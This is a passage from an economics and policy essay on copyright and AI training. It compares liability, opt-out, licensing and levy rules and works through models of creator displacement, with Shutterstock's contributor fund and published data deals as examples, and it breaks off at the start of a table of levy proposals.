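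γ > ρ² / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ (rho) is the average leakage and γ (gamma) measures how much human work lowers training costs. At a leakage of 50 per cent, γ has to exceed 0.25, which means that human work made with full effort cuts the cost of reaching a given model quality by about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent, it has to cut the cost by about 29 per cent.

These thresholds are low partly because of how Gans scales the two markets. Under full copyright, the AI product adds eight times as much total surplus as all the creators' work, even though the company trained it on none of that work, so a small improvement in AI can outweigh a large loss in the quality of human work. The formula shows what matters for the choice between full copyright and free use, but its numbers are no guide to actual policy.

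Liability avoids this choice because, if creators can recover all their lost profits, they invest as much as under full copyright while the company still trains on everything. When ρ is 0.5 and γ is 1, total surplus is 0.56 under full copyright, 0.61 under free use and 0.70 under liability. Gans compares replacing copyright with liability to replacing a ban with a tax on the harm.

The company must be able to afford the compensation. In the numerical version it always can, because the scaling keeps damages below an eighth of its profit from the AI product. A real company whose model displaced a large part of a creative industry might not have the money.

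### The cost of proving a loss

Gans argued for liability in the October 2026 essay *Permission to Learn*. Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, agrees that negotiating over every work is a problem but objects that the remedy would be too expensive for many creators to use. Gans concedes that claims are costly and that smaller creators may struggle to collect.

In the example, suppose an author has to spend 1.50 on lawyers and experts to recover the loss of 2. The claim is worth making, but the author still loses 0.50 on the book and would have done better not to write it. The rule keeps these ten authors writing only if proof costs each of them less than 1, or half of what they recover. If the company had to pay the costs of successful claims, all ten would write, but those costs would reduce the combined gain from 380 to 365, only slightly more than under free use.

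Even a wealthy author may be unable to prove lost profits. Gans, in *How should we deal with copyright and AI?*, defines these as what a creator would have earned if the AI had not existed, minus what the creator earns now. Suppose a romance novelist's income falls from $40,000 to $25,000 in the year after a new chatbot appears. AI-written romances may have taken some readers, but the latest book may also have been weaker, or readers may have moved on to fantasy.

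Researchers can estimate an average loss for a large group, as Goldberg and Lam did for stock images, but a single novelist has no comparison group. If writers used several companies' models to produce the competing romances, a court would also have to divide the loss among those companies, even though few of the writers disclose which model they used.

The comparison used to measure a creator's loss matters just as much. In Gans's formal model, a creator loses income only when the company uses that creator's own work. The definition of lost profits instead compares the creator's profits with what they would have been without the AI. A large model rarely depends on any one author's books, so a rule that compensated authors only for the use of their own books would pay most of them nothing. A rule based on a world without the AI would cover displacement properly, but a company could owe money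 to an author whose books it never used.

Gans would let creators claim only if their losses exceed a threshold, which keeps administrative costs down. In the example, a threshold of 3 would exclude all ten authors, so the result would be the same as under free use. Gans suggests that the threshold could be a share of a creator's revenue. This would help a poet who loses half of a small income, but the poet's claim might still be worth less than the fee of the expert needed to prove it.

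Brinsa also worries that creators could lose their claim over training and get no new remedy in return. This would happen if the court in the case against OpenAI found training fair and Congress did not pass the legislation that the compensation scheme requires. Gans has filed a brief in that case, and OpenAI quotes it in support of fair use. Gans would also stop courts from awarding damages for training copies without proof of loss. The threat of such damages led to Anthropic's settlement, which pays authors without making them show what sales they lost over a year.

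Some authors would refuse permission at any price. Gans accepts that liability overrides their moral claim to refuse and suggests that an opt-out might preserve it. Brinsa adds that an exception justified by high bargaining costs should end when those costs fall, so a court should judge a model trained in 2028 by the licensing market of 2028.

### When free training runs out of new work

In Gans's model, people create works and an AI company trains its AI in a single round. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, add a second round, in which the company can improve its AI with works people made in the first. The government decides in advance what fee the company pays for each work it trains on (zero under free use) and how much copyright protection AI-made works get compared with human-made ones.

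More skilled people are more likely to make something good by hand, and only good works earn money. Using AI costs less than working by hand and helps the least skilled most, but AI output earns less if the law protects it less. The most skilled therefore work by hand, people in the middle use AI, and the least skilled may create nothing.

In Yang and Zhang's numerical illustrations, a good human-made work earns its creator 0.6 and any work costs 0.3 to make by hand or 0.05 with AI. Without AI, half of the people would create by hand and half would create nothing. Using their formulas and an early model of modest quality, the following shares of people create by hand once AI is available, if the company buys every good human-made work at the stated fee:

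| Copyright protection of AI-made works | No training fee | Training fee of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of human-made works | 33% | 44% |
| The same as human-made works | 0% | 14% |

Whether the fee is useful depends on how much the company needs new work. If it has a huge unused archive, it can improve its model with that, so the chance that it will buy any particular new work is close to zero. A fee then raises the cost of training without encouraging anyone to create. Yang and Zhang find that in this case, letting companies train for free is best for AI quality, creators' income and total surplus. They suggest video generation as an example.

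Once the company has used up the archive, it can improve its model only with new human work. If AI-made works also get full copyright, nobody in the example creates by hand unless the company pays a fee for training, so without a fee the model stops improving. With a moderate fee, some people create by hand again. If AI-made works get weaker protection, enough people create by hand even without a fee, and free training can still be better. A very high fee doesn't help, because the company buys nothing and creators get no income from training.

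A government that cares most about AI development may therefore want to charge AI companies more than a government that cares most about consumers would, which is the reverse of the usual political argument. In this model, free training does less harm under American law, which denies copyright to AI-generated material, than it would if that material were fully protected. Courts in China, by contrast, have granted copyright in some AI-generated images. Yang and Zhang cite evidence that denying copyright affects incomes. Prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 per cent after a US court held that AI-generated art could not be copyrighted.

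The model probably understates the harm to human creators. In the model, a good human-made work earns the same amount however many AI-made works are on sale, so AI draws people away from working by hand but takes no customers from those who continue. The case for a fee also depends on whether AI companies need new human work, which varies by field.

Yang and Zhang's reasoning supports paying for new work more strongly than paying for old archives. Paying a novelist today for a book from 1995 cannot increase the number of books written in 1995. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) similarly concludes that policy should sustain the flow of new, high-quality data, and that copyright should not insure the income from existing works. Paying for past training may still be fair, but it encourages future work only if it leads creators to expect to be paid again.

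### Would a right to refuse bring a good price?

*Market Design for AI* finds that even if creators had individual rights over their work, AI companies would underpay them, because the company sets the price. This would happen even if bargaining cost nothing, so it is a separate problem from the usual objection to a permission rule, which is that bargaining costs too much. In the paper's basic model, the quality of the AI's output is exactly half of what would be best for society.

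The most original creators reduce their effort the most compared with that ideal. Conventional creators duplicate much of each other's work, so they wouldn't put in much more effort even in a perfect market. But the model assumes that creators can sell only to the AI company. A novelist who earns a living from readers would keep writing even if the company paid nothing, so the estimate of one half doesn't apply to publishing.

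Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani sketch an early proposal for a data intermediary that would negotiate for many creators at once, as collecting societies do in music. AI companies would pay it a large fixed fee for access and a small additional fee for each work. The low fee per work would give them little reason to leave works out of training, while the fixed fee would supply most of the money. The intermediary would also move some income from popular, conventional creators to original ones. The conventional majority might vote to stop this, so control of the intermediary could matter as much as its payment formula.

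Collective bargaining could also make the permission rule workable in the example. If a single agreement for all 100 books cost 5 to negotiate and the fee led the ten threatened authors to write, the combined gain would be 375. Liability would produce a gain of 380 if proving losses cost nothing, but only 365 if proof cost 1.50 per claim. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on whether negotiating for a group costs less than proving individual losses.

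*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training, which such a group could license. Because this right would be separate from existing copyright, owners would not have to wait for courts to decide whether AI training is fair use. According to RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, the proposers believe current law cannot support a workable licensing market whichever side wins the lawsuits.

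Supporters of a learnright, like Judge Chhabria in the Meta case, reject the comparison between AI training and human learning. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era* points out that no person could take in thousands of artists' work and produce endless variations on it. Gans draws a similar distinction based on harm. A person who summarises business books or teaches economics from textbooks rarely damages the authors' sales, so the law has little reason to interfere.

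However, a learnright alone would still leave most creators with little bargaining power individually, although Pasquale and colleagues expect markets to produce a reasonable sharing of revenue. A romance novelist who refused to license her books could also still face competition from a tool trained on other people's romances.

### Europe's opt-out in practice

The European Union already lets copyright owners opt out. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for online material. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on how far Article 4 covers generative AI.

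The rule is easy for AI companies to follow because they don't have to contact the owners of unreserved works. But a reservation is often attached to a website instead of the work itself. A photographer can block crawlers from her own site, but not from a newspaper site that publishes the same picture. She may also act too late, since a reservation made after training does not remove the picture's influence from a finished model. Creators who have never heard of Article 4 have, in effect, agreed to let companies train on their work.

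Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to respect robots.txt files and other suitable standards. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission is trying to get AI companies and rightsholders to agree on more such standards. The Commission is also finishing a study of a central registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprints, so that an AI company could identify a photograph wherever it found a copy. Every creator would still have to register their works, and the registry would work better for pictures and recordings than for an article that someone has paraphrased.

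*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief paid for by Meta, supports the opt-out but calls for a standard, machine-readable way to reserve rights, to make the opt-out less uncertain. Biga argues that no balance is best for everyone, because easier access to data means less direct income for its owners. Biga also points out that creators remain protected when an AI's output infringes their copyright. But this protection doesn't cover competing works that copy nothing.

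On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called the current framework insufficient in a non-binding resolution. Under its proposals, summarised in the Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the EU's intellectual property office would keep a list of works excluded from training, and the Commission would examine how AI companies could pay for past uses. Members opposed letting companies buy a global licence to train on everything for a flat fee.

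The Commission has since begun preparing new legislation. It opened a call for evidence on 13 May and could publish a proposal in 2027, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright*. The call drew 442 responses, which MLex, a regulatory news service, describes as stubbornly divided. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, asked for more effective opt-outs. In the autumn, the Commission issued a more detailed questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, which covers licensing, enforcement and AI imitations of performers. The Commission has not committed to replacing the opt-out with a requirement to get permission.

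### Britain, Australia and the United States

British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train on creative work unless the rights holder opted out, as the EU does, and many musicians and writers protested. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred this approach, but it did not choose another. Commercial training in Britain therefore still generally requires permission. But a company can train a model abroad and then offer it to British customers, and Getty failed to show in court that such a model was itself an infringing copy.

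Australia has neither an American-style fair use rule nor a general exception for data mining. Its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the possibility of an exception in August 2025. The government ruled it out that October and turned to other options, including a paid collective licensing system. Such a system would reduce the bargaining costs in Gans's model while keeping the right to payment.

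In the United States, the Trump administration regards training on copyrighted works as lawful and has supported OpenAI in the New York case. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts, but consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law. That could give creators more bargaining power, but if courts decide that AI companies can train on copyrighted works without paying, the companies will have little reason to negotiate.

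Some members of Congress want to require permission. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without their express consent. The TRAIN Act, another Senate bill, addresses only disclosure and would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a company had trained on their works.

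### Finding out what a model learned from

All four rules depend on some information about training data. Under a permission rule, an author has to discover unauthorised use before suing over it. Under an opt-out rule, someone has to check that companies respected the opt-outs. A liability rule requires a link between a model and an author's work, unless the law compensates for displacement regardless of training. Even a free-use rule may apply only to lawful copies. The authors who sued Anthropic could win payment for piracy only because they learned where its books came from.

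Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. They must list large public datasets and describe private ones. For web material, they must name their crawlers, say when they collected it and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026.

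Such a list may include a newspaper publisher's domain, but it will not include the titles of novels, and it may omit a photographer's small website if the site falls outside the top 10 per cent. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies answer requests about works on particular domains. It limits the compulsory summary partly to protect trade secrets, since a full list would show competitors how a company built its model.

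California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to describe their datasets in general terms, including their sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the company bought or licensed them. An author can therefore find out that a model was trained on copyrighted books, but not whether their own were among them.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Joe Mullin argued that developers could not comply. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and companies can register software without publishing the code. Mullin's employer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also expects the cost of the requirement to strengthen the largest AI companies.

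This objection is serious if developers must identify the owner of everything they collect, but much weaker if they only have to answer specific requests. An author could submit a book, and the company could search its training data for matching passages without working out who owns the rest. The company would need to keep searchable records, which costs money, and its search might miss altered copies. But it could keep most of its dataset secret, and the author would learn whether the book had been used and could then decide whether to license that use, refuse it or sue.

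## Does a share of AI revenue protect creators from displacement?

An author whose book was used to train an AI might agree to license it for a share of the AI's revenue. She would not have to prove a loss, and her payments would grow as the AI attracted more customers, but she could lose the readers she still has. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) finds that payment can raise creators' incomes while reducing their sales, because a platform that pays for training data has less reason to keep selling the works.

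### A platform that sells photographs and AI pictures

Their economic model describes a platform that sells creators' works alongside an AI trained on them, as some stock-image sites do. Suppose the creators are two photographers, H and L, whose pictures have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6. Each buyer wants one picture. Buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with L's style at one end and H's at the other. A picture is worth its quality minus the distance between its style and the buyer's taste, so a buyer 0.1 from L's end would pay up to 0.5 for L's picture and nothing for H's.

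The AI fits every buyer's taste exactly. Its quality is half the photographers' combined quality, plus whatever it could achieve without their work. In this example the second part is zero, so the total is 0.7. If one photographer withdraws, the AI's quality falls and it becomes harder to steer, so buyers far from the remaining photographer's style have to put more effort into their prompts.

The platform sets one price for all photographs and another for AI pictures. Photographers receive half the revenue from their own sales. Staying on the platform costs photographer H 0.045 and photographer L about 0.034, or 5.625 per cent of each one's quality. A photographer who can't cover this cost leaves and takes her training data with her.

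Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Without payment, photographers have to allow training if they want to sell on the platform, and the platform keeps all the AI revenue. With payment, they can refuse, and those who accept split half of the AI revenue equally. Both photographers accept, so the AI is equally good under either rule.

### More income, fewer customers

The model's formulas give these results for the example:

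| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers who choose H | 45% | 35% | 5% |
| Buyers who choose L | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose AI | – | 50% | 95% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.133 | 0.073 | 0.001 |
| Platform's profit | 0.123 | 0.463 | 0.351 |
| H's profit | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.140 |
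| L's profit | 0.010 | 0 | 0.133 |
| Total surplus | 0.299 | 0.569 | 0.625 |

An AI picture is worth 0.70 to every buyer, so the platform charges 0.70. When it doesn't pay for training, it keeps all of that, but only half of the 0.45 price of a photograph. It would prefer to sell only AI pictures, but L would then leave. When a photograph is priced at 0.45, L's half of the revenue exactly covers her cost. At 0.50, only 10 per cent of buyers would choose her, and she would leave.

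If L left, the AI's quality would drop to 0.4. It would also appeal to the same buyers as H's photographs, so the platform could not sell both. If those buyers chose the AI, H would leave too. The platform would earn at most 0.08 without L, compared with 0.4625 with her, so it holds down the price of photographs.

Under the payment rule, L receives 0.166 from AI revenue, almost five times her cost, and stays even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform now keeps half of every sale of either kind, so it gains from selling a photograph only if the price is above 0.70, which is more than anyone would pay for L's work. At 0.75, H still sells to the few buyers whose tastes are closest to H's style.

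AI's share of sales therefore rises from 50 to 95 per cent, although the AI is no better and no cheaper. Buyers lose almost all their surplus, because most of those who used to get a photograph for less than it was worth to them now pay full value for an AI picture. Total surplus still rises by 0.056, because AI pictures suit most of these buyers better than the photographs did. Buyers were best off before AI arrived, since the platform captures everything that AI adds.

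Suppose the AI improves, so that its quality without the photographers' work rises from zero to 0.1. Its price rises to 0.80 with or without payment to the photographers. Without payment, the photographers' sales and incomes stay the same, because the platform still has to keep L in business. With payment, nobody buys photographs any more, but both photographers earn more than before the improvement.

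The platform in the example would not pay voluntarily, since paying would lower its profit from 0.4625 to 0.351. Luo and colleagues find that a platform may choose to pay if creators' costs are high, because keeping them in business through sales is then expensive. In the example, L's cost would have to exceed about 0.043 for the platform to choose to pay, but at 0.044 she could not have stayed in business even before AI.

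### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

Luo and colleagues based their payment rule on a fund run by the stock-image company Shutterstock, which began offering its contributors' pictures as training data in 2021. Shutterstock told contributors in October 2024 that they receive an average of 20 per cent of the revenue, divided according to how much of each person's content a dataset contains. Downloads of pictures made with the company's own AI generator also add money to the fund.

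Since January 2023, Shutterstock's contributors have been able to keep their work out of future datasets. Only about 1 per cent had done so by that November, according to Shutterstock (2023). This fits the model, because a photographer who refuses gives up her share without gaining any customers. Shutterstock also accepts some pictures only as training data, including ones it would not offer to ordinary buyers. Their creators, like L, earn from AI without selling a picture.

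Creators probably don't earn much from AI training. In a survey of 58 photographers, the median payment was $0.0069 per image, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, someone with 1,000 pictures would have received about $7, which is what seven sales might bring on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. In the example, by contrast, L's training income is nearly four times what she used to earn from sales.

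The size of the share matters. Luo and colleagues assume that creators get the same share of AI revenue as of their own sales, and leave the case where the two shares differ to future research. Shutterstock's contributors get 15 to 40 per cent of their own sales, according to PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal*.

If the photographers in the example still got half of their own sales but only 20 per cent of AI revenue, the platform would keep 0.56 from each AI picture. That is more than it could earn from any photograph, so it would stop selling photographs. H would get 0.025, less than the 0.034 that H earns with no payment for training. L would get 0.036, and the platform 0.56.

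The platform would therefore introduce such a payment voluntarily and could cut the share to about 13 per cent before H left. Creators could lose their customers and get little in return under a law that required payment without setting a minimum rate.

Shutterstock's recent results also differ from the model. According to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), paid downloads fell to 90.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, from 111.7 million a year earlier, and content revenue fell by 19 per cent. Revenue from data, distribution and services fell by 76 per cent to $15.8 million. Even if all of that came from data licences, a 20 per cent share would be only about $3 million, spread over a catalogue that already held 615 million images in 2023.

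A single quarter may be unusual, and the figures don't show how much of the fall in downloads AI caused. But content revenue per download stayed at roughly $1.74, so there is no sign that Shutterstock raised the price of photographs to steer buyers towards AI.

### Who sets the prices?

The platform in the model can charge 0.75 for a photograph because nobody else sells similar ones. But Shutterstock competes with Getty Images, which abandoned their planned merger (Ray, 2026, *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*). Cheap general-purpose AI also limits the price of AI pictures. If general-purpose AI left every buyer with a gain of 0.2, the platform could charge at most 0.50 for its own AI pictures, and buyers would keep some of the benefit.

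The result also requires that the platform earn money when buyers switch to AI. Shutterstock also sells training data to outside developers, a business it says it expanded in March 2026 (Shutterstock, 2026), but it doesn't set the prices of their tools. If it made photographs more expensive, some buyers would switch to those tools and Shutterstock would lose the sales.

### What if creators can't take their data back?

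Even without payment, the photographers have some protection, but only because the AI gets worse when they leave. Luo and colleagues consider this decline most realistic when training licences have to be renewed or the platform needs a steady flow of new pictures. At Shutterstock, opting out affects only future datasets.

Suppose the platform could use L's and H's old pictures forever. Without payment, it would sell only AI pictures, and both photographers would leave with nothing. A 50 per cent share of AI revenue would make them much better off and slightly reduce displacement, because H would get 5 per cent of the buyers back. So payment increases displacement only where creators could otherwise threaten the platform's supply of data.

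L's departure also removes a large part of the training data, whereas losing one photographer would barely affect a real site. The model's logic can still hold with many photographers, because a price change affects all of them at once. If a price drove out the weaker half, future training data would include none of their pictures.

A share of AI revenue protects contributors only if the platform needs their pictures. Shutterstock tells contributors that it built its image generator with partners including OpenAI and LG, which trained their models on its datasets. It says a newer feature sends each request to the best-suited AI model. If one of those models works well without the contributors' pictures, the company has little reason to protect their sales, whether or not it pays them.

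### Prompting effort and payment by contribution

The example assumes that buyers get the AI picture they want without effort. If prompting takes effort, the platform has to charge less for AI pictures, and photographs become more attractive. L still loses all her customers until the effort reduces the AI picture's value to buyers by about 0.24, or a third. Beyond that point she sells again, but at first to only 2 per cent of buyers, compared with 15 per cent without payment. AI tools have become easier to direct, so this protection is likely to shrink.

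Luo and colleagues also divide the photographers' money by how much each one's work improves the AI, instead of equally. In the example, this lowers L's profit from 0.133 to 0.109 and raises H's from 0.140 to 0.164, but prices and sales stay the same. If L's pictures improve the AI very little, she may not cover her costs this way, though she still can with equal shares, at least when the photographers differ somewhat more in quality than in this example. Paying by contribution also requires someone to measure the contributions.

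A formula based on sales would work differently. In September 2026, Adobe paid contributors a bonus for pictures it had considered for training its Firefly models, based partly on how many licences those pictures had sold. If training income depended entirely on sales, L would earn nothing once buyers stopped buying her photographs. The platform would then have to keep selling her photographs to keep her data, just as it would if it paid nothing for training.

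### The missing next generation of work

Nobody in the model creates anything new over time. L's pictures keep the AI's quality at 0.7 even if she never takes another photograph. In reality, a photographer who earns her income from old pictures may stop taking new ones, and the AI may fall behind.

Payment would no longer raise total surplus if it led to so little new work that the AI's quality fell by about 9 per cent, from 0.70 to below 0.64. But payment could instead lead to more new work, since both photographers earn more and could afford to keep working. Luo and colleagues leave this question open. The answer probably depends on whether the money rewards new pictures or old ones, as in Yang and Zhang's model of training fees.

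### A bonus for works that people want

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) finds that paying creators can increase the amount of human work. In its model, the platform takes a commission on whatever creators upload and doesn't sell AI pictures itself. Creators can either make a picture by hand, at a cost, or generate one for free, and the platform can't tell which they did.

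Suppose half of a site's visitors want pictures of common dog breeds and half want rare ones, but nine out of ten AI pictures show common breeds. With the paper's illustrative settings, about 95 per cent of the pictures on the site are AI-made, and only 14 per cent show rare breeds. Because rare-breed pictures are scarce, each earns more. The platform can therefore offer a bonus for any picture whose revenue passes a threshold, without checking how the creator made it.

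A bonus worth half the cost of a handmade picture raises the handmade share from about 5 to 16 per cent. Rare breeds then make up 25 per cent of all pictures, and the site's revenue rises by nearly 5 per cent because more visitors find what they want. Creators also receive the bonus for AI pictures of rare breeds, but few get such a picture by chance.

Chaimanowong argues that such a bonus can also raise the platform's profit. In this example, it does so only if the platform keeps more than 64 per cent of revenue. Chaimanowong puts the commissions of companies such as YouTube and Meta at 30 to 45 per cent. A platform with a commission below 64 per cent could still profit from the bonus if its revenue depended more on the supply of works.

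Chaimanowong reaches a different conclusion from Luo and colleagues mainly because of who earns money from AI in each case. A platform that sells AI pictures can gain when they replace photographs, but one that only takes a commission loses revenue when AI fills it with pictures that too few visitors want. The payments also differ, since L gets paid for training data that nobody buys as a picture, while the bonus goes only to works that attract an audience.

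Chaimanowong sees a further risk in paying by volume, as Shutterstock does. If a platform can't recognise AI pictures, people can upload large numbers of them to claim a bigger share of the fund. Shutterstock bans contributors from uploading AI-made pictures to its main library, but it still has to detect those who do.

### When the platform's AI takes part of the audience

Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, study a platform that doesn't pay for training. Their main example is a search engine whose AI summaries take a share of the revenue that websites would otherwise earn from visitors.

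Suppose there are 100 websites and the summaries take 20 per cent of their revenue. According to the model, 20 sites close and the others raise their prices to readers by 25 per cent, where the "price" can be money or the annoyance of advertisements.

The websites set their own prices, and charge more because they keep less of what each reader pays. Photographs also became more expensive in the example with L and H, but there the platform set the price and raised it to move buyers to its AI. AI reduces the number of creators here because any number of websites can enter or leave, whereas L stays on as a supplier of training data.

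The search engine leaves websites some of the revenue because it also sells tools to software developers, and those tools are more useful when they draw on more websites. To keep the websites, it must leave them enough of their audience, much as the photo platform had to protect L's sales when it didn't pay her. Paying websites for training might weaken the search engine's incentive to protect their audience too, but the model doesn't include such a payment.

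The model does include a cost that the search engine bears for each creator's website, which Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas suggest could represent the cost of enforcing copyright. They conclude that a higher cost would make the search engine take less from creators, but their equation for its profit implies the opposite. If each website costs the search engine more, it will want fewer of them, and it can get rid of some by taking a larger share of their revenue. The websites receive none of this cost as income. A payment to them would help cover their expenses, so more of them could stay open.

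## Who would receive the money from licences and levies?

Shutterstock runs a fund that gives its contributors a share of AI revenue, but few other creators have such an arrangement. When an AI company pays for training data, it usually signs a private contract with a publisher or platform, and the people who made the works have no part in the negotiation.

### What AI companies have paid for

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) compiles 73 publicly known deals for AI data. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in six and the AI search company Perplexity in three. News was the most common material, with 26 deals, followed by images, academic publications and posts by website users.

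Neither side disclosed a price for 57 of the deals. The other 16 total at least $677 million. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, about $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* puts AI companies' total commitments to news publishers at about $3 billion. Publishers hope for a licensing market of up to $30 billion within a decade, which is less than half a per cent of the $7 trillion that AI infrastructure may cost over the same period.

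Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of these has a published amount, $2,500. Other creators may have received money under secret terms, and News Corp can spend its income on journalists' salaries. But Jia and colleagues report that Reddit earned $203 million from data licences up to early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

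News publishers have mostly sold their archives for lump sums. As far as is publicly known, their contracts include no royalties for creators that grow with the use of the material or the AI company's later revenue. A publisher paid a flat fee therefore earns no more if the company's chatbot becomes a great success, even if the publisher loses many of its readers to it.

### Why large companies deal with each other

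As in the example with 100 authors, negotiating over a single book can cost more than the book adds to a model's value. A contract with a large publisher may cost about as much to negotiate, but it can cover a million articles. The Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson adds in *Generative AI* (2025) that developers need the files themselves as well as permission to use them, and that publishers have the files and the staff to deliver them.

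Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) cites a British Film Institute study that counted more than 79 licensing agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. The paper warns that only well-funded developers can make such agreements, which leads to a two-tier market. Paying News Corp $50 million a year is a minor expense for OpenAI, but it would exceed the budget of many start-ups. A publisher could offer a start-up a lower price, but may not find a small contract worth the lawyers' time.

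A law that made everyone buy licences could widen this gap, because the established companies trained their early models on material they hadn't paid for, while new competitors would have to pay from the start. Samuelson suspects that the established companies would welcome this barrier to new competitors.

### From the copyright owner to the author

When an AI company pays to use a novel, the money goes to whoever owns the right to license it. Authors, illustrators and performers often transfer their economic rights to publishers, studios and record labels, so stronger copyright can raise these companies' income without raising the creators'. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, examines this problem in *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

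Suppose an AI company pays a publisher €1 million to train on 2,000 novels, or €500 per novel. An author who is entitled by contract to half of any licensing income receives €250 for each novel. An illustrator who sold all rights to the cover for a single fee receives nothing. Many older contracts don't mention AI, so the parties may disagree about who can sell the right to use a book for AI training. Samuelson notes that authors could argue they never transferred that right, because nobody had AI in mind when they signed.

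The European Parliament claims that training AI on creators' work without paying them violates their fundamental rights. Izyumenko points out that international human rights law protects authors' material interests in their own work, but that a company that bought the copyright can't automatically rely on this protection. A payment defended as the author's human right should therefore reach the author.

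Izyumenko considers two ways to achieve this: a general AI levy for culture, and a legal right to payment that creators keep even after transferring their copyright. According to Rijo, Izyumenko finds weaknesses in both. The right to payment would do little for a new author if a publisher could include a waiver in its standard contract, so the law would have to forbid such waivers.

### Licensing in groups

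Collecting societies could spread the cost of negotiation over many creators. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, announced a collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain have also announced AI licences. Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management*, which the Copyright Clearance Center published, that such societies are uniquely equipped for the task. The societies already have networks to build on. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, describe an international federation for text and images with more than 160 members in around 90 countries.

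Collective licences for AI training are still rare in the EU. A voluntary licence covers only creators who have joined, and independent creators may not know about it or have time to sign up. An AI company that buys one therefore still risks lawsuits from creators who haven't joined. Collecting societies are also in a weak bargaining position if the company has already bought the most valuable archives directly from their owners.

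AI companies can also stay out. GPT-NL, a Dutch language-model project, trains only on licensed material. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes the project's payment arrangement as a levy created by contract. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make the arrangement worthwhile, have no reason to sign.

Extended collective licensing solves part of this problem. A collecting society negotiates one licence, and the law extends it to non-members unless they opt out. Spain published a draft decree for such a system in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected. Under the draft, developers would have had ten working days to stop using a work after its owner opted out. As Wolters Kluwer points out, the draft included no procedure for removing a work from a model already on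 the market.

### Proposals for a compulsory payment

A levy requires no contract. Mistral, a French AI company, called for a European content levy in 2026, and Open Future, a European think tank, published a more detailed plan that November. A charge based on revenue suits a developer of Mistral's size, because the company would pay much less than its American rivals and wouldn't need lawyers to negotiate with thousands of publishers. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (Open Future, 2026) discloses that the think tank consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but says the proposal is Open Future's own.

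Under the plan, any company that sells access to an AI model in the EU would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access if it trained the model on publicly available content. Open Future doesn't set the percentage. The company would owe the levy wherever it is based and wherever it trained the model. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open-source model would have to pay.

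In exchange, creators would lose the right to opt out of training for anything they make publicly available. Material behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could still license it or refuse. This suits a newspaper with paying subscribers, but an illustrator who needs a public portfolio to find clients would have to choose between being visible and controlling whether their work is used for training. The levy also doesn't cover retrieval, so publishers would have to negotiate separately over AI answers that use their pages.

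India's government proposed a compulsory payment in a December 2025 working paper. According to Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, AI companies would pay an amount linked to their revenue, and collecting societies would pass it on to registered rightsholders. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known free copyright licences, prefers a levy that gives individual creators no claim to the money. *Key Issues* (2026), its October submission to the European Commission, proposes a general fund for openly available information.

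| Proposal | What the payment is based on | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
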